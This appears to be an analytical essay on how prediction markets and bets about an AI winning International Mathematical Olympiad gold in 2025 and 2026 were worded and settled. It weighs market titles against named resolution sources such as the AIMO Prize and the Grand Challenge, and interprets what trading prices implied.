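- One of the two named organisations has to declare a winner. Neither did, so the answer is no.
- An AI has to reach a gold-level score, and the two organisations are just convenient places to check. The olympiad's president confirmed DeepMind's 35 points, so the answer is yes.

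The medal reading is implausible, because nobody would knowingly pay for shares in something the olympiad's regulations exclude. The real disagreement is about whether a declaration was necessary. Under the rules, a declaration is enough for the market to settle as yes, but nothing in them makes it the only way. However, the rules name the two organisations as "the resolution source", which would have little point if the resolver could look anywhere.

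Polymarket settles such disagreements through the UMA process, in which traders typically have about two hours to challenge a proposed outcome. A first challenge usually leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. Voters earn a reward for siding with the majority and lose a little of their stake otherwise, so each has a reason to pick the answer they expect the others to pick. That probably favours a plain reading of the rules over an argument about what the title was meant to cover.

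The last trades suggest that few people expected such an argument to succeed. One trader sold 264 yes shares, which would have paid $264 if yes had won, for a total of 26 cents. Another paid $99.90 for 100 no shares, for a profit of ten cents. In a serious dispute, yes shares would normally cost much more, because the vote might go either way. The prices suggest that the market settled as no, but they don't rule out a challenge that other traders ignored.

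Another Polymarket question treated an AI gold as something that had not yet happened. According to Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition*, the market paid out if none of five AI milestones, including "AI wins IMO gold medal", occurred between 19 September and 31 December 2025. No olympiad took place in those months, so the item made little sense unless the July results had not counted and a named source might still declare a winner. Alternatively, Polymarket may have copied it from a list of open questions without much thought. "Nothing happened" last traded at 99.9 cents, although DeepSeek had released its model within the period.

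Polymarket had avoided this problem a year earlier. Struct's *Will an AI win the 5 million AI Math Olympiad prize* records $273,000 of trading on whether anyone would win XTX Markets' main prize by 31 July 2024. An announcement by XTX Markets, the IMO or the prize's organisers would settle the market. DeepMind announced a silver-level score six days before the deadline, but this caused no difficulty because the question and its sources were both about the prize.

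The 2025 question had a broader title, but its sources were suited to the prize and no longer included the IMO. If Polymarket had kept the IMO on the list, yes buyers could have made a strong case by citing the IMO president's statement that DeepMind had earned "a gold medal score".

### Kalshi's two verifiers

Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had $88,019 in trading volume by the spring of 2025, when a yes contract cost about 30 cents. Under its rules summary, the market resolves to yes if an AI "has won the gold medal" before 1 January 2026, with the outcome verified from the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets".

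Kalshi's wording is close to Polymarket's but differs in two ways. Polymarket needed a declaration from either source, while Kalshi's "and" could mean that both had to agree, which would have made a yes almost impossible because the Grand Challenge was inactive. But Kalshi did not tie the verification to the challenge or the prize, so XTX Markets could in principle have confirmed that DeepMind's model had reached gold without giving DeepMind any money.

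Kalshi's description of the market also gave buyers little warning about the open-source condition. It states that the AI must attempt the current paper, that training on earlier problems is allowed, and that contamination is a concern, but it does not mention open-source code. Buyers could learn of the condition only by looking up what each of the two verifiers rewarded.

Kalshi decides its outcomes itself, so a challenge would have gone to the exchange rather than to a vote of token holders. Kalshi's rules, like Polymarket's, point to a "no" settlement without a statement from either verifier. It is unclear whether Kalshi settled the contract that way or accepted other evidence.

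### What the low prices were forecasting

In the spring of 2025, a trader on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that the real-money markets were "probably about an open source AI". This was a good guess. The wording of those markets did not mention open source, but the sources they named made it matter whether the AI was open source.

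The price of a yes share combines two probabilities:

price of yes ≈ P(an AI reaches gold) × P(the resolver counts it, if one does)

If Manifold's 70% was a fair estimate of the chance that an AI would win gold, a real-money price of 30 cents implies a chance of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%, that a gold would count. Real-money traders would then have thought it slightly more likely than not that a gold would fail to count. This estimate is rough because the two markets had different traders, and Manifold's figure also reflected the chance that a gold would break Manifold's own rules. Real-money buyers may also have wanted a discount for tying up their cash until the end of the year.

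After July 2025 the first probability was close to one, so anyone still trading on Polymarket was betting almost entirely on how the market would settle. A price of a tenth of a cent meant traders saw practically no chance of a yes settlement.

This affects what the prices show about people's expectations of AI. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that prediction markets had priced a gold in 2025 as unlikely. That is fair for Manifold's market on the 2025 contest, which stood at 38% in early July, but less fair for the real-money markets, where a low price was partly a correct forecast that two organisations would stay silent.

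Mowshowitz also quotes Mikhail Samin, who considered the olympiad markets "incredibly underpriced". Someone who agreed and bought yes on Polymarket would have been right about AI's mathematical ability but would have lost their whole stake unless they sold in time.

### Bets that a person decided

Manifold's market on the 2025 contest had much more detailed rules. An AI had to earn a gold-medal score on that year's problems, taking at most 4.5 hours on each set of three. It could not use the internet or have seen the problems beforehand, and its proofs could be formal or informal. "Reliable publications" had to report the result by 20 August, a month after the olympiad. The creator said a month would allow time to finalize and publish results but limit the risk that solutions had leaked into a model's training data.

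Both companies' claims fit these rules if the resolver believes what the companies said about time and internet access. The claims came more than four weeks before the deadline, and the press reported both, so the rules favor a yes resolution. The rules also excluded a gold on the 2024 paper or any earlier one, so traders here had no reason to repeat the argument about o3-mini from the Christiano–Yudkowsky market.

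The creator's description of a gold-medal score as "top ~50 human performance" could still have caused a dispute, because 72 students won gold in 2025. Of these, 27 scored more than 35 points and the other 45 scored exactly 35. An AI with 35 points would come joint 28th, which is inside the top 50, but someone who placed it at the bottom of the tie would put it outside. The phrase was most likely a rough description of "gold", and a sensible resolver would have ignored it.

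The Christiano–Yudkowsky market had a play-money version and a prize-backed version with the same criteria. Manifold managed and resolved the prize-backed version itself, and cancelled it seven months before any AI reached gold. Someone explaining the decision hoped to make a more robust version for cash prizes.

One trader asked in the comments about a case in which the public generally agreed that a model had won gold, but nobody knew how long it ran, how many attempts it made or exactly what procedure it used, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky commented. The criteria worried people because they had no rule for such a case. Traders could accept the creator's judgment when the market used play money, but with cash prizes, Manifold would have had to defend a decision that depended on two people who had no duty to make it.

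The third example is a private bet between the internet user azsantosk and Michael Vassar. azsantosk announced the terms on 11 May 2023 in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. They were similar to those of the Metaculus question, except that a closed-source AI would also count. Mowshowitz agreed to adjudicate any dispute between the two.

The exception for closed models mattered most in 2025, because it removed the condition that OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems did not meet. The two men could also consider any evidence they liked, and someone else could decide if they disagreed. Settling the bet did not require the Grand Challenge or XTX Markets to do anything.

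Mowshowitz's post gives a good idea of how he would have ruled. He wrote that both companies had models with gold-medal performances. He considered Terence Tao's concerns about undisclosed test conditions valid, but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models. He mostly trusted OpenAI's score because he thought someone would probably have spotted a serious mistake in the published proofs. He called the result of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet less than clear-cut because of the hardest problem, which was not part of the Vassar bet. By this reasoning, azsantosk should have won, though it is unclear whether Vassar paid or whether Mowshowitz ever had to rule.

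### Metaculus and open-source AI

*When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* stayed open after the 2025 results because the models behind them were not open-source. azsantosk had mentioned the open-source condition in 2023, and Metaculus had "open-source" in the title by 2024, so the condition was not added late to avoid paying anyone.

Mowshowitz's post quotes someone who listed the median forecasts for an AI gold over the years. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. The list ended with a "final result" of 2025, as if the question had closed, but that result belongs to a broader question than the one being forecast.

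The Metaculus forecasters hardly changed their estimate. In 2024 their median date was July 2026, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from March 2025 to October 2028. After the companies' announcements, the question was still open and the estimate was 15 August 2026. A reader who missed the question's condition might think the forecasters had ignored the companies' results.

In September 2022, qumeric (2022) posted a similar Metaculus question about the informatics olympiad, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, without "open-source" in the title. That question resolved earlier, with a date of 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the forecasters' estimate of 28 November. The informatics olympiad takes place in summer, so the result must have come from a test on an earlier contest's problems. A trader on Manifold cited Metaculus' informatics criteria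 as an example of rules that allow such tests, provided that the model has not seen the problems.

By July 2026, Metaculus' mathematics question had candidates such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. That model's gold-level total in Cline's test came from several attempts, so Metaculus' staff would have to decide whether such a test was fair and whether the model was open enough.

"Open-source" can mean different things. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without publishing the training data or the software that manages its attempts. Manifold's question on a perfect score by an open-source AI in 2026 requires the model to be open-weight but allows the surrounding software to be closed. The rules also limit the AI to the same real time as students and allow it to reason in parallel.

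Another Manifold market, on models the public could access before the 2025 olympiad, resolved to no because the models with accepted gold-level results were not yet available outside the companies.

### The same wording in 2026

Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* on 12 November 2025, almost four months after the first gold announcements. It has the same wording and the same two sources as the 2025 question, with only the dates changed.

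In June 2026, before the contest, Struct recorded trades in "yes" shares at 82 cents. In July, AI systems earned perfect scores, which was better than the question required, but the price then fell. By August, Polymarket listed it at 15% in one place and 22% in another.

Under the price formula, June's price of 82 cents implied at least an 82% chance that the resolver would count a gold if an AI won one. By August, when gold-level scores were no longer in doubt, that implied chance had fallen to 15–22%. The drop is odd because the rules had not changed, so either the traders had changed their minds about them or different traders had arrived.

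The market was also very small. Struct counted 99 traders in June and about $6,000 of trading in total. In the latest week of trades, only one trader, enrico-vasaio, bought "No" shares, paying roughly $13 in total. So little money could move the price that it is poor evidence of what people in general believed. The 2025 question, with 929 traders and $1 million of volume, is a better guide to how traders read this wording.

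Polymarket's commentary on the 2026 market instead attributes the low price to the lack of any AI among the registered contestants, though it accepts that olympiad markers verified perfect scores for Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems. This is the medal reading again, and it would rule out a yes until the olympiad admits machines, even if an open model won the AIMO Prize. The silence of the named sources explains the price better, because they were silent in 2025 too and the rules expressly mention them.

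They also explain why a yes share was worth more than a tenth of a cent in August. By then, downloadable models had reached gold-level scores in outside tests, and the AIMO organisers had until 31 December to award their grand prize. A price of 15–22% is reasonable if the outcome depends on a prize committee, though it would be high if the rules made a yes impossible.

The table compares the main bets. For the markets, the stake is the total value of trades, which counts the same money again each time it changes hands. Mana is Manifold's play money.

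| Bet | What had to happen | Resolver | Named source | Stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025 | "Any AI gets a gold medal" by 31 December 2025 | UMA process | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | About $1 million | Last trades point to no |
| Kalshi, 2025 | An AI "has won the gold medal" before 1 January 2026 | Kalshi | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | $88,019 by spring 2025 | Rules point to no; settlement unclear |
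| Manifold, 2025 contest | Gold-medal score under exam time limits, reported by 20 August 2025 | Market's creator | "Reliable publications" | About 280,000 mana by early July | Rules point to yes |
| Manifold, Christiano–Yudkowsky, play money | Either man acknowledges an AI gold | Market's creator | Christiano or Yudkowsky | About 5 million mana | Yes |
| Manifold, Christiano–Yudkowsky, prize-backed | The same | Manifold | Christiano or Yudkowsky | Entries for cash prizes | Cancelled in December 2024 |
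| Metaculus | An open-source AI wins gold | Metaculus staff | None | None | Still open after the 2025 contest |
| azsantosk and Vassar | An AI wins gold, open or closed | The bettors, then Mowshowitz | None | $500 | Terms favour azsantosk; payment unclear |
| Polymarket, 2026 | "Any AI gets a gold medal" during 2026 | UMA process | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | $10,014 by August 2026 | Open; yes at 15–22% in August |

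### Should the title or the rules have decided?

The argument for settling Polymarket's market as no is that traders had agreed to its rules. The rules listed the sources from the start, and anyone could look up what the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize required. Some people evidently did, since the discussion on Manifold had linked the low real-money prices to the open-source requirement months before the contest. A trader who bought no because of the sources was relying on those rules, and settling the market by its title would have moved that trader's money to people who had not read them.

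Naming a source in a market's rules also protects traders on both sides from a hasty or biased decision. On 19 July 2025, the evidence for a gold medal was a company's own announcement, based on marking by people the company had chosen. A resolver who had to judge such claims might have paid out on a weak one.

The case for yes starts from the first sentence of the rules, which covers any AI, open or not. On this view, the sources were supposed to provide evidence of the event. The lack of confirmation from them was poor evidence that it had not happened, because one was inactive and the other was looking for a different kind of model. By the end of July, published proofs and a statement from the olympiad's president had given traders better evidence than either source could have offered.

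The title also matters because it is all most people read. A newspaper that quotes a market at 18% or 30% presents the figure as the chance that an AI will win gold, and readers can't tell how much the figure reflects doubts about a prize committee. So the forecast can mislead the public even if the market settles correctly under its rules.

"No" was the better way to settle the 2025 bets, although it was the wrong answer to the question in the market's title. The rules were badly drafted, but requiring a declaration gives the named sources a purpose, and traders had been able to account for that reading when they bet. Polymarket could have fixed the mismatch for 2026 by adding the IMO to the sources or putting the AIMO Prize in the title. Instead, it kept the old wording while the 2025 market was still open and the problem was obvious.
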